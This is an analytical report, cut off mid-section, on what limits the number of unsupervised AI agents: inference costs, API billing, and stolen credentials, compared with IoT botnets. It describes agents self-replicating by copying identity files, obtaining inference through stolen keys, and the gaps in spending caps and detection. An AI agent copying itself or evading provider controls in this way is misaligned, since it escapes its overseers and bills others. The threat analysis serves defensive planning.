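# Inference cost, API billing and stolen credentials as limits on how many AI agents can run unsupervised

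## What an AI agent needs from its host, compared with IoT malware

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the model's output, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The machine that runs the program is its host. The model usually runs elsewhere, in the data centre of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the program reaches it over the internet through a paid interface, the model API. Every request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Providers bill by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it costs money each time, either for the account holder or for whoever owns or rents the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model.

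Ordinary malware has no inference costs, and it has spread widely. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. The largest botnets consist mostly of cheap internet-connected equipment, the "internet of things" (IoT), such as cameras, home routers and digital video recorders. Four of them together had infected more than three million devices by March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Disrupt World's Largest IoT DDoS Botnets* (2026). A criminal might install an unsupervised AI agent on a machine, or an earlier copy of the agent might. How many machines run such agents at a given time (the host population), and whether that number could match the botnets', depend partly on what hardware an agent needs and probably much more on who pays for the inference.

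### Files, framework and model

OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework created by the developer Peter Steinberger, shows how an agent divides into parts. It spread rapidly from late January 2026 and runs in the background on its owner's computer. While the owner sleeps, it does things such as reading files, browsing the web, sending email and executing commands, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026).

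A handful of text files make one OpenClaw agent different from another. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a Northeastern University research group that runs several of these agents, explains what each file does. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and values. AGENTS.md sets operating rules, including when to speak and how to behave in group chats. MEMORY.md holds what the agent should retain between sessions, and dated logs hold rougher notes. The agent can rewrite any of these files. *Personality Self-Replicators*, by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2026), estimates that they total about 50 KB.

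The framework is the software that uses the files. It is the same for every OpenClaw agent, and anyone can download it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. The paper describes the framework as a local gateway that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging channels, stored memory, tools and a scheduler.

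The model supplies the decisions. On each turn, the framework sends the model a prompt built from the identity files and the latest message or tool result, then carries out the action the model returns. The model retains nothing between calls, so the framework has to send the files every time. This also makes the model easy to swap. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, two agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, a model whose parameters anyone can download, all on the same framework.

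A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, 20 million times the size of the identity files. A slow home connection of 10 megabits per second would upload the files in 0.04 seconds and the model in about nine days. An agent that can leave its model where it is therefore has very little data to copy.

### Why one more infected camera costs almost nothing

Mirai, the malware that made IoT botnets famous, appeared in August 2016. It got into devices by trying common factory passwords, and its operators used the infected devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic to knock it offline. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers seven months of its activity and reports nearly 65,000 infections in the first 20 hours and a brief peak of 600,000. Someone published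 the source code in autumn 2016, and Mirai's descendants still hit the same kinds of device. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026) reports that after the authorities disrupted one descendant, Kimwolf, in March 2026, it split into more than 20 competing botnets, and the number of devices active in attacks each day rose from roughly 1 million to 8–9 million by the network company Nokia's count.

Mirai can run on many devices because it needs few resources. In *Analysis of Mirai Malicious Software*, Sinanović and Mrdovic (2017) found that the part that runs on the device is written in C, which produces small, fast programs, and that the build script compiles it for ten types of processor. Once running, it deletes its own file and stays in memory, so it takes up no storage, and a reboot removes it. Among the samples that Antonakakis and colleagues collected, 74% were for three common types of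 32-bit processor.

Devices in this class have very limited hardware. HiSilicon's *Hi3516C Professional HD IP Camera SoC* (2012), the data sheet for a camera chip of the period, specifies a single 440 MHz processor core. The chip is typical of this class, though nothing ties this exact model to Mirai. Low-end routers have as little as 32 MB of memory and 4 MB of storage, according to *Warning about 4/32 devices*, a notice from OpenWrt, a project that makes replacement router software.

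Sending attack traffic does not strain such hardware much either. In *The Impact of DoS Attacks on Resource-constrained IoT Devices* (2021), Tushir, Sehgal and colleagues had a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer with 1 GB of memory, flood a second one for 60 seconds. Processor use on the sending board rose by 10% or 19%, depending on the type of traffic, and memory use fell slightly. Energy use rose by up to 38%, which is only about a watt for a board this size. They generated the traffic with a standard network-testing tool rather than Mirai, so the figures don't include Mirai's constant scanning for new victims.

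The owner of the device pays for all of this. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, infected devices with Mirai in a lab to estimate what one attack had cost the owners of the devices used in it. Their total was $323,973.95 across 24,000 devices, or about $13.50 each, according to Krebs on Security (2018), the security news site that was attacked. Most of that was for bandwidth, with only a small increase in electricity, according to The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018).

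The operator's own costs are tiny by comparison. *Business Model of a Botnet* (Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis, 2018) estimates that infecting a device costs about $0.09, the middle of the range that criminals charged around 2011 for installing malware on other people's machines. It assumes the operator pays this again every month because reboots clear the infection. With $2,400 for hosting, a botnet of 30,000 devices costs about $5,200 a month, or 17 cents per device. Adding one more device costs only the 9 cents, or roughly a hundredth of a cent per hour over a month of continuous running. The paper calls its upkeep figures for IoT botnets speculation, and the true cost may well be lower because Mirai finds new victims by itself, but even a cost ten times higher would hardly restrain anyone.

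### Remote-model and local-model hosts

How an agent compares with this depends on where its model runs. A remote-model host runs only the agent's program, which calls a model over the internet. A local-model host also runs the model. This distinction doesn't depend on whether the model is open. Kimi K2.5 is an open model, but the machines that Shapira and colleagues rented had only 20 GB of storage each, far too little for a model of its size, so the agents that used it must have called it remotely.

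| | Mirai-type malware | Remote-model host | Local-model host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory | What a cheap camera or router has | For OpenClaw, one 64-bit core and 1 GB | The same, plus room for the model: 2 GB per billion parameters at two bytes each |
| Storage | None once running | 500 MB | 500 MB plus the model |
| GPU | No | No | Yes, for all but small models |
| Network | Contact with the operator's server; bandwidth for attacks | Constant access to the model API | To fetch the model once, then for the agent's tasks |
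| API key | No | Yes | No |
| Recurring cost | Power and bandwidth, at the device owner's expense | Every token, at the account holder's expense | Power, and rent if the GPU is not the operator's own |

The figures for remote-model hosts come from *Raspberry Pi*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation. It rates the Raspberry Pi 3B+, which is similar to the board in the flooding test, as workable "but sluggish", and advises against a smaller board with 512 MB of memory. It also warns against running models on any Raspberry Pi, because even small models are too slow to be useful.

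Most of the devices that Mirai infected in 2016 would not meet these requirements. A 32 MB router has about a thirtieth of the required memory, and many of the devices have the wrong type of processor. OpenWrt notes that most packages that need encryption will not fit on routers with 4 MB of storage, and an agent needs encryption to call a model API.

Hardware limits probably keep large models off the typical infected device, but they seem unlikely to keep out agents that use a remote model for long. OpenClaw is a large, general-purpose program, and a bare agent that sends text to an API and executes the commands that come back could be far smaller. The devices are also improving. Kimwolf infects Android devices, which tend to have more memory than an old camera, and Censys expects botnets to gain resources as household equipment becomes more powerful.

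### Copying once, paying every hour

A person can set up OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi at home and enter their own API key. An article from Raspberry Pi, the boards' maker, describes an employee who used an agent on one, with a personal OpenAI key, to create a photo booth for a wedding. The board costs $35–80 once. OpenClaw advertises "no monthly fees", which is true of the hardware but doesn't account for the API charges for the model.

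An agent runs up a model bill even when it is idle. Shapira and colleagues explain that, by default, the framework wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, which adds up to 48 calls a day. If nothing does, the model replies with a short code that the framework discards. If most of the 50 KB of identity files is sent with each call, at roughly four characters to a token, an idle agent uses about 600,000 tokens a day. This rough estimate leaves out the framework's own instructions and any conversation history, which add to the total. An agent at work uses much more, because every action leads to another call.

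If the owner or the agent copies the files to a second machine, the copying takes a moment and costs almost nothing, but the two copies together make 96 idle calls a day on the same account. A thousand copies would make 48,000. If *N* copies each run for *h* hours a month at a price of *p* per agent-hour (one agent operating for one hour), the monthly bill is *N* × *h* × *p*. The price varies a great deal with the model and the workload, but for a host that uses a remote model it is never zero, and the bill grows in proportion to the number of hosts for as long as the copies run. A botnet operator's bill also grows with the number of devices, but each device adds only cents a month, because its owner unwittingly pays for nearly everything the malware uses. Malware on a camera can steal the owner's power and bandwidth, but few cameras hold a model account that an agent could use.

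### Replication by copying files

*Personality Self-Replicators*, published by eggsyntax in March 2026, bases its argument on how easy it is to copy an agent. Earlier discussion of self-replicating AI was mostly about models copying their own weights to another machine, which is hard because the files are huge and some companies have begun to guard them. An agent like OpenClaw doesn't need to copy the weights. It can put its identity files on a server and start the framework there, and the copy can then call the same model as the original. In a harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself. While she sleeps, it uses her account with a hosting company to create a server, downloads OpenClaw, moves its files across and starts the second instance. The worrying case follows the same steps, but nobody controls the resulting copy.

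eggsyntax then argues that copies will vary, since any edit to the files is a mutation, and that those better at persisting and spreading will become more common. eggsyntax expects the resulting harm to resemble that of computer viruses, such as scams, spam and stolen computing power. It would be much less severe than the harm from models that copy their weights, but would arrive sooner because it takes less skill. Hosting companies, model providers and payment services could each cut such agents off, with varying success.

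eggsyntax considers the technical steps trivial for current models, but the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested in February 2026 often got stuck during installation and needed human help. They also very rarely used the scheduler to pursue goals on their own, even when told to act autonomously. Bugs in OpenClaw caused some of these problems. The findings cover only early-2026 models in one framework, and better models could quickly make them out of date.

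Money looks like the more durable obstacle. *Personality Self-Replicators* points to free hosting services and to users who leave a credit card within the agent's reach, but concedes that an agent will probably have to raise funds over time. The free services it names supply a server, which costs less than the model calls the copy still has to make. In the BobClaw example, both instances bill Alice's account unless she has arranged something else, so she can stop both by revoking one key. Selection would then favour copies that find another source of inference by earning money, stealing access or running a model on somebody's GPU.

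The idea appeared earlier in RepliBench, as eggsyntax acknowledged in a note added later that month. RepliBench is a set of tests that Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025. It deals mainly with copying weights but includes the case where only the agent moves, which it labels "API only". It also measures the ability to obtain resources separately from the ability to copy weights. Of the two, an agent that moves without its model needs only the ability to obtain resources.

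## What an hour of agent operation costs

The price of an agent-hour depends on how often the agent calls its model and on how many tokens go through each call. Providers charge one rate for input tokens (everything the program sends) and a higher one for output tokens (everything the model writes). Most charge a much lower rate for input that they processed recently and still hold in a cache. This gives:

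*cost per agent-hour = calls per hour × (new input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price)*

The token counts are averages per call. Providers quote prices per million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest generally available model, at $8 for input and $40 for output.

### Why agents use so many tokens

The agent's program has to send the whole history of the task with every call, along with the identity files. According to *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the input at each turn contains the previous turn's full input and output. The program also adds the result of any action it has just carried out.

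Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 2,500 more, of which the model writes 500 and tool results make up 2,000. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is a little longer than those tool results. Because each call resends the whole history, the 33rd call sends 90,000 tokens, and the 33 calls together send 1.65 million. Doubling the number of steps would raise the total to about 6 million, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

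Frameworks limit this growth by replacing a long history with a short summary. If the agent does this whenever its context reaches 90,000 tokens, cutting it back to 10,000, the average call contains 50,000 tokens of input, which is still 100 times what the model writes in reply.

### What caching saves

When a model reads a prompt, it computes a set of intermediate values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. These values depend only on the text up to that point, so if the next prompt begins with the same text, the provider can reuse the stored values (the KV cache) and process only what is new. This suits agents well because they mostly add text to the end of a history. If an agent edits an instruction near the top, the provider has to reprocess everything after the edit.

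In the example, each call reuses an average of 47,500 of its 50,000 input tokens, or 95%. Measured rates are similar. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, reports a hit rate of about 92% with 384 sessions running at once on one server. Vercel, a company that routes requests to model providers, shows a rate of 96% on its page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

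Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens on most of its models. On Fable 5.2 it charges a fortieth, or $0.20 per million. Storing new text in the cache for five minutes costs 25% more than normal input, or $10 per million tokens on Fable 5.2 rather than $8. Storing it for an hour costs twice the normal input price.

### A busy hour at late-2026 prices

This example assumes an agent that calls its model 120 times an hour, or once every 30 seconds. In that hour it sends 300,000 new tokens and 5.7 million cached ones, and the model writes 60,000. The table shows what the hour costs with Fable 5.2, Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic's cheapest current model) and Kimi K3, an open-weight (downloadable) model. The Kimi K3 price is the one listed by the hosting company Together AI in *Kimi K3*.

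| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Kimi K3 (Together AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million: new / cached / output | $10 / $0.20 / $40 | $0.125 / $0.01 / $0.50 | $3 / $0.30 / $15 |
| 300,000 new input tokens | $3.00 | $0.04 | $0.90 |
| 5.7 million cached input tokens | $1.14 | $0.06 | $1.71 |
| 60,000 output tokens | $2.40 | $0.03 | $0.90 |
| **Cost of the hour** | **$6.54** | **$0.12** | **$3.51** |
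| Cost of the hour without caching | $50.40 | $0.63 | $18.90 |

The same hour costs over 50 times as much on Fable 5.2 as on Haiku 5.5, so model choice affects the cost far more than any other term in the formula. Caching cuts the bill by a factor of five to eight.

The cached price deserves more attention than it usually gets, since it applies to 95% of the input. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives GPT-6 Astra headline prices of $10 and $50, 25% more than Fable 5.2's. But Astra's cached input costs $1 per million tokens, five times as much as Fable 5.2's, and the busy hour comes to $12.45, nearly double the cost with Fable 5.2. This assumes that both models need the same number of tokens for the same work, which is probably false. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model on OpenAI's list, has the same prices as Haiku 5.5.

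Some open-weight models cost about as little as Haiku, though Kimi K3 is not cheap. According to Yotta Labs (2026), which rents out computing power, the Chinese lab DeepSeek charges $0.15 for new input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output on its V4.1 Flash, and double that at peak times. The busy hour costs 10 cents off-peak and 20 cents at peak. If the peak hours are still those in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, which cover about a fifth of the week, running an agent day and night costs an average of 12 cents an hour. On the older V4 Flash, the busy hour costs 15 cents from the independent host Doubleword, which limits how much it sells for immediate use.

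### How realistic the token counts are

Two benchmarks record how many tokens agents use per request. In one set of runs, Quilici and colleagues found a median of 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000 input tokens. *AA-AgentPerf*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, has smaller requests, with a mean input of about 27,000 tokens and a median output of about 150. The example's 50,000 input tokens fall between the two benchmarks' figures, and its 500 output tokens are above both. The higher output figure seems right, because a few very long replies pull the mean well above the median.

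With the benchmarks' own figures, 120 calls an hour and 95% caching, Fable 5.2 would cost about $9 an hour for the heavier pattern and $3 for the lighter. On Haiku 5.5 the heavier pattern could cost much more than the formula gives, because Anthropic charges five times as much for any request with a prompt over 100,000 tokens. Both data sets come from coding agents, and an agent that sends phishing emails or looks for weak passwords might need much less history.

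The call rate is the least certain assumption. Vercel reports that GPT-6 Astra takes 1.9 seconds to start and then writes 62 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply takes about 10 seconds. An agent whose tools respond instantly could make about 360 such calls an hour. At that rate, an agent using a similarly fast model at Fable's prices would cost nearly $20 an hour. An agent that waits several minutes for each command to finish would cost a small fraction of that.

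Published hourly figures can mislead because they are based on very different amounts of work. Anthropic's price page gives an example of a one-hour coding session on its mid-priced Opus 5.5 that costs $0.58, or $0.43 with caching. But the session uses only 50,000 input tokens in total, as many as the busy agent sends in a single call. The busy agent's hour would cost $3.84 on the same model. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about a dollar an hour for another model, MiniMax M2.5, "under certain configurations". That is plausible for a mid-priced model but hard to compare without the token counts.

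The formula leaves out some costs, such as web search fees. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per thousand searches, or a cent each. This is negligible beside a Fable agent's bill, but 12 searches an hour would double the bill of a busy Haiku agent. An agent that uses a browser on its host avoids the fee but still incurs token charges for each page.

### An agent that mostly waits

Like a hijacked camera, an unsupervised agent might spend most of its time waiting for commands. Suppose it wakes four times an hour, twice OpenClaw's default rate, and each time makes one call with 20,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens. About 12,500 of the input tokens are identity files like OpenClaw's. The rest are the framework's instructions and tool descriptions, which can be long. Anthropic's browser tool alone adds about 6,600 tokens.

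The hour costs $0.66 on Fable 5.2, $0.25 on Kimi K3 and less than a cent on Haiku 5.5. The Fable agent makes a thirtieth as many calls as the busy agent but costs a tenth as much, because the five-minute cache has expired each time it wakes and all of its input is billed at full price. Storing its instructions once in the one-hour cache and reading them three times would cut the cost to $0.35. At OpenClaw's default of two wake-ups an hour, the longer cache saves nothing, because storing the text costs as much as sending it twice.

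An operator can save far more by having an ordinary script do the waiting. The script can check for new messages every few minutes without using tokens and call the model only when it finds one. Anthropic also charges half price for requests sent in batches, which it processes when convenient. But an agent has to see each result before it can take the next step, so a 30-step task would have to wait for 30 separate batches.

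### Sharing a rented GPU

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on a rented GPU pays by the hour instead of by the token. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives rental prices for the hardware used in its experiments, in which models broke into test servers and copied themselves across. A single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, costs $1–2 an hour and can run Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. Two of the newer H100s cost $5–8 an hour and can run a 122-billion-parameter model.

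These figures overstate the price of an agent-hour for anyone running more than a few agents, because they assume that each agent has a GPU to itself. An operator of that size would share GPUs among agents, as Anthropic shares them among customers. This probably explains why, on these figures, a fairly small open model would cost 8 to 16 times as much per hour as Haiku 5.5.

To write one token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from its memory, and this reading takes most of the time. Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 GB at two bytes per parameter, and an A100 reads about 2 TB a second, so each pass takes about 27 milliseconds. With one agent, the pass yields one token, or about 37 a second. But the parameters are the same for every agent. Once the GPU has read them, it can use them to compute the next token for ten agents in almost the same time, and the total rises to nearly 370 a second.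 This is batching. It also fills the gaps that each agent leaves while it waits for its tools. The cost is then:

*cost per agent-hour = hourly rent ÷ number of agents the hardware serves at once*

If ten agents share the A100, each costs 10–20 cents an hour. Ten is an illustration, and the real number depends on how long the agents' histories are and how slow their replies can acceptably be. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that adding agents raises a system's total output but slows the output for each agent.

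Memory is the other limit, since the stored values for every agent's history must fit beside the model. Quilici and colleagues measured this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. The server had room for about 43 million tokens of history, and 384 sessions averaging 112,000 tokens each just about filled it. The older B200 has two-thirds of the memory but had room for only half as many tokens, because the model takes up the same space on both. With 196 sessions, the share of input that the B200 server could reuse directly from GPU memory fell to 73%.

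The number of agents a GPU can serve varies widely with the hardware. Artificial Analysis ran the same model on different systems and counted how many agents each could serve at 20 tokens a second per agent, with replies starting within 10 seconds in 95% of cases. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) reports 57.5 agents per GPU for NVIDIA's GB300 and 1.4 for its older H200. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warns that it may have more room for improvement. Even so, the H200 result shows that one GPU per agent can be roughly right when a very large model leaves little memory for anything else.

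At 1.4 agents per H200, an agent costs $1.80–2.90 an hour if the GPU rents for the H100's $2.50–4 an hour, which is probably too low for an H200. If the newest GPUs rent for $6 an hour and each runs 48 sessions, as Quilici and colleagues did on the B300, an agent costs about 13 cents an hour. A thousand agents would need 21 B300s, or three of these servers, compared with more than 700 H200s.

The cost of renting GPUs to run Kimi K3 can be compared directly with the cost of buying its tokens through an API. According to SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X*, a small customer can rent this AMD GPU for $2.10 an hour, and serving agents on it at 50 tokens a second each costs $0.36 per million tokens. If that figure counts cached input as well as new, as "total tokens" suggests, the busy agent's 6 million tokens cost $2.18 on rented GPUs, compared with $3.51 at Together AI. The saving depends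 on running enough agents to keep the hardware busy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs most of an eight-GPU server, so a lone agent would cost about $17 an hour.

A rented GPU also costs the same when its agents are idle, so renting makes sense for someone who runs many busy agents from one place. An API makes more sense for someone who runs only a few agents, or whose agents mostly wait. Agents that share a rented server all depend on one rental account, much as hosts that call a remote model with a shared API key all depend on one model account.

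### Falling prices, growing appetites

The price of the cheapest usable models has fallen quickly. In autumn 2025, Anthropic charged $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Haiku 4.5. About a year later, Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth of that and is presumably the better model. The busy hour would have cost $1.25 on Haiku 4.5. Before this drop, the price of Anthropic's smallest model had risen fourfold over two generations, from $0.25 for input and $1.25 for output on Haiku 3.

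OpenAI's prices also fell within 2026. An earlier version of its price list has GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. By October, GPT-6 Luna cost half as much for input and less than half as much for output.

Cost per task at a fixed score measures the price of a capability better than token price does, because token price ignores how many tokens a model needs. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Artificial Analysis' finding that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5, released three months earlier, on the firm's coding agent index at less than half the cost per task. OpenAI attributes part of such savings to Astra's shorter outputs, which made its tasks cheaper than those of earlier models despite a higher price per token. If the cost per task halved every three months, it would fall by a factor of 16 in a year, but one pair of models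 is weak evidence for a trend.

The best models have become cheaper more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a price cut of only a fifth from the previous version. An operator who always wants the newest model will therefore benefit much less from falling prices than one who is content with year-old capability, which may well be enough for an agent that sends spam or tries stolen passwords.

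Much of the fall comes from better hardware and software. On one open-weight model, Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 did 12 times as much agent work per dollar as an H100. Software improves within months. Vaughan reports that the GB300 served 61,354 agents per megawatt in Artificial Analysis' test in June 2026. Forkast gives 91,507 for the same system at the same speed, apparently from a later update.

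A model's prices can also rise after its release, but the increase for DeepSeek's V4 Flash made little difference to the cost of running an agent. The model cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output when it came out in April, according to Apidog, which makes software for working with APIs. By September, DeepSeek was charging $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak and twice that at peak, but it had also cut the price of cached input to less than a cent off-peak. A busy agent running day and night would have cost about 18 cents an hour in September. In April it would have cost between 14 and 22 cents an hour, depending on the exact cache discount.

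Longer tasks and subagents both push costs up. Agents use more tokens as people give them longer tasks. SemiAnalysis used to test hardware with single requests of 8,000 input tokens, and the median request in its agent data is 11 times as long. Sessions in Artificial Analysis' benchmark run for up to 200 turns. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each of which makes its own calls, so what looks like one agent on one host could cost as much as a thousand. Qu and colleagues also contrast falling inference prices with the heavy token use of frameworks such as OpenClaw, and point out that there were no good benchmarks that measured an agent's revenue and costs together.

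The other is the shortage of memory chips that demand from AI data centres caused in 2026. Memory largely determines how many agents a GPU can serve, so a long shortage could slow the decline in prices or raise rents for a time, though the shortage did not prevent the price cuts of autumn 2026. I expect the cost of a fixed task to keep falling fast and the cost of an agent-hour to fall more slowly, since users spend part of the saving on longer histories and more calls.

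### From one agent to a thousand

The table below applies these figures to a month of 730 hours. "Busy" is the agent that makes 120 calls an hour, and "waiting" is the one that makes four. The GPU rows are for hardware that always has enough agents to fill it. No row includes the cost of the host.

A busy agent on Fable 5.2 costs about 800 times as much as a waiting one on Haiku 5.5. Even that waiting agent, the cheapest at $6 a month, costs more than 60 times the 9 cents it takes to add a device to a Mirai-type botnet. One person with a good salary could afford a thousand waiting agents on a cheap model, but a thousand busy ones on a frontier model would need the budget of a sizeable company, unless the agents can earn the money or make someone else pay.

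| Model and where it runs | Activity | Per agent-hour | Per agent per month | 1,000 agents per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, API | Busy | $6.54 | $4,770 | $4.8 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, API | Waiting | $0.66 | $480 | $480,000 |
| Kimi K3, Together AI's API | Busy | $3.51 | $2,560 | $2.6 million |
| Kimi K3, Together AI's API | Waiting | $0.25 | $180 | $180,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, API | Busy | $0.12 | $91 | $91,000 |
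| Claude Haiku 5.5, API | Waiting | $0.008 | $6 | $6,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek's API | Busy | $0.12 | $87 | $87,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek's API | Waiting | $0.015 | $11 | $11,000 |
| Kimi K3, rented MI355X GPUs | Busy | $2.18 | $1,590 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, rented B300 GPUs at an assumed $6 an hour, 48 agents each | Busy | $0.13 | $91 | $91,000 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, rented A100, one agent each | Any | $1–2 | $730–1,460 | $0.7–1.5 million |
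| Qwen3.6-27B, rented A100, an assumed ten agents each | Any | $0.10–0.20 | $73–146 | $73,000–146,000 |

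## How model providers can cut off an agent through accounts and billing

An agent that calls a remote model needs an account that someone pays for, and the provider can refuse its next call. Nobody can cut off a hijacked camera this way. How well refusing calls works against unsupervised agents depends on how soon the provider notices them and how easily the agents find another account.

### What happens to a single request

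When an unsupervised agent on a rented server calls Claude through Anthropic's API, Anthropic sees the API key, the task history and, as with any internet request, the network address it came from.

The API key identifies an organisation, Anthropic's term for a customer account. If the owner has deleted the key, the request fails before the model reads anything. If the key is valid, Anthropic knows which account to bill but not who is using the key. A thief's request differs from the owner's only in its contents and the address it comes from.

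Anthropic also limits API use according to an organisation's record as a customer, through the usage tiers described in its *Rate limits*. A new organisation may start in the lowest tier, Evaluation, whose limits are low partly to prevent fraud, and Anthropic moves it up automatically as it builds a history. Customers can't get a higher tier by making a deposit or purchase, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, but those who already use half of their limits can ask for more. Setting up a large group of agents on a new account is therefore slow, which makes an established company's key more attractive to steal.

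Rate limits cap how fast an organisation can use each model. In the Start tier, the first with standard limits, an organisation can send Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests and 500,000 new input tokens a minute, and receive up to 100,000 output tokens a minute. Cached input doesn't count towards the input limit. The busy agent in the earlier cost example uses 5,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens a minute, so 100 such agents would reach both token limits. Anthropic refuses requests over the limit within seconds, since it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second. It can also refuse requests when an organisation's usage rises sharply, as it would if an agent copied itself to hundreds of hosts overnight.

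The spending cap would stop those 100 agents much sooner than the rate limits would slow them down. A Start organisation can spend up to $500 a month, and 100 busy agents on Fable 5.2 would spend $500 in 46 minutes. Every request would then fail until the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic raised the limit.

The same $500 would keep about 80 agents waiting for commands on Haiku 5.5 for a month. The Scale tier's rate limits would allow about 7,500 such agents, which would cost about $45,000 a month, far below the tier's $200,000 cap. Spending caps seem to defend well against a sudden, expensive swarm but poorly against a large number of agents that do very little.

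These checks all rely on counting, but Anthropic also receives the full text of each request, so it can look for signs of fraud, hacking or an agent copying itself. A cloud company that only rents out hardware knows much less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that such companies could use billing records and basic technical data to tell training from inference and to measure how much computing a customer uses. The companies could not check more detailed properties without access to the customer's code and data.

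Copies of one agent might be fairly easy to recognise, because they would all send nearly the same identity files with every call. But an operator could vary the files, or split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. Detection based on content is probably the slowest and least certain of these checks, especially if a person has to review the account before the provider closes it.

### Hard caps, prepaid credit and alerts

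A customer's $1,000 "budget" may be a hard cap or only an email alert. With a hard cap, the provider refuses further requests once spending reaches that amount. Prepaid credit works similarly because requests stop when the balance runs out. With an alert, the provider notifies the customer but lets spending continue.

| | Stops requests by default | Stops requests if the customer sets it up | Only notifies | Delay |
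|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Monthly cap of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on tier | Lower limit for the organisation or part of it | | None given |
| OpenAI | Usage limit that OpenAI assigns; empty prepaid balance | Hard limit for the organisation or a project | Spend alerts | Slight overspending possible |
| Google (Gemini API) | Monthly cap of $250, $2,000 or $20,000 and up, depending on tier; empty prepaid balance | Project cap | Alerts-only budgets | Up to about 10 minutes |
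| AWS (Bedrock) | No spending cap for most customers | Project limit, in limited release, or a control the customer builds | Budgets; anomaly alerts | 8–12 hours between budget updates |

At OpenAI, a spending limit that a customer enters is only a target until they also turn on enforcement, according to OpenAI's *Spend limits*. OpenAI has changed how it enforces these limits over time. Willison (2024) welcomed a new monthly cap for projects because OpenAI would reject requests above it. In a later thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a user complained that the budget had become a "soft" threshold and that requests above it still went through. OpenAI has since brought hard limits back. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists four billing reasons why a request can fail: the customer's limit for the whole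 organisation, their limit for one project, OpenAI's own limit and an empty balance.

Google added its Gemini API caps in 2026 after developers received unexpected bills, according to PPC Land. New customers usually have to pay in advance and can hold up to $5,000 in credit. When the balance reaches zero, every key in every project on that billing account stops working at the same time, according to Google's *Billing*. But customers can have Google charge their card automatically whenever the balance runs low, which Google recommends to avoid interruptions. The prepaid balance then no longer limits the loss, and the customer depends on the tier's cap or on a separate monthly limit for automatic charges.

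Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, sells models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. Its budgets mostly produce alerts. According to an article on governing Bedrock costs on AWS re:Post, the company's support site, alerts don't stop spending, so customers need to add their own mechanism to do that. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. Its automatic detection of unusual spending did not cover other companies' models on Bedrock until AWS (2026) extended it in August. A newer feature pauses a whole project when it reaches its limit, but AWS has released it to only a limited number of customers.

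These delays can be expensive. At Fable 5.2's prices, 100 busy agents spend $654 an hour. If the provider's billing data is ten minutes old, they can overspend by about $109. If the first warning comes after 8 to 12 hours, the agents will have spent $5,200–7,800, and they will keep running until someone reads the warning and acts on it.

The largest customers often have the least automatic protection. Anthropic sets no monthly cap for organisations in its Custom tier, and Google's caps don't apply to customers who pay by invoice. These customers can presumably afford to monitor their own spending, but a few hundred extra agents would be harder to notice among their normal traffic.

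Caps on model use don't necessarily stop rented hardware. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes caps that cover the Gemini API and three other services. These caps don't shut down computing or storage that the customer already has running. An agent that calls Gemini would lose access to its model, but one that runs an open-weight model on a Google server could continue.

### Leaked keys and the bill for them

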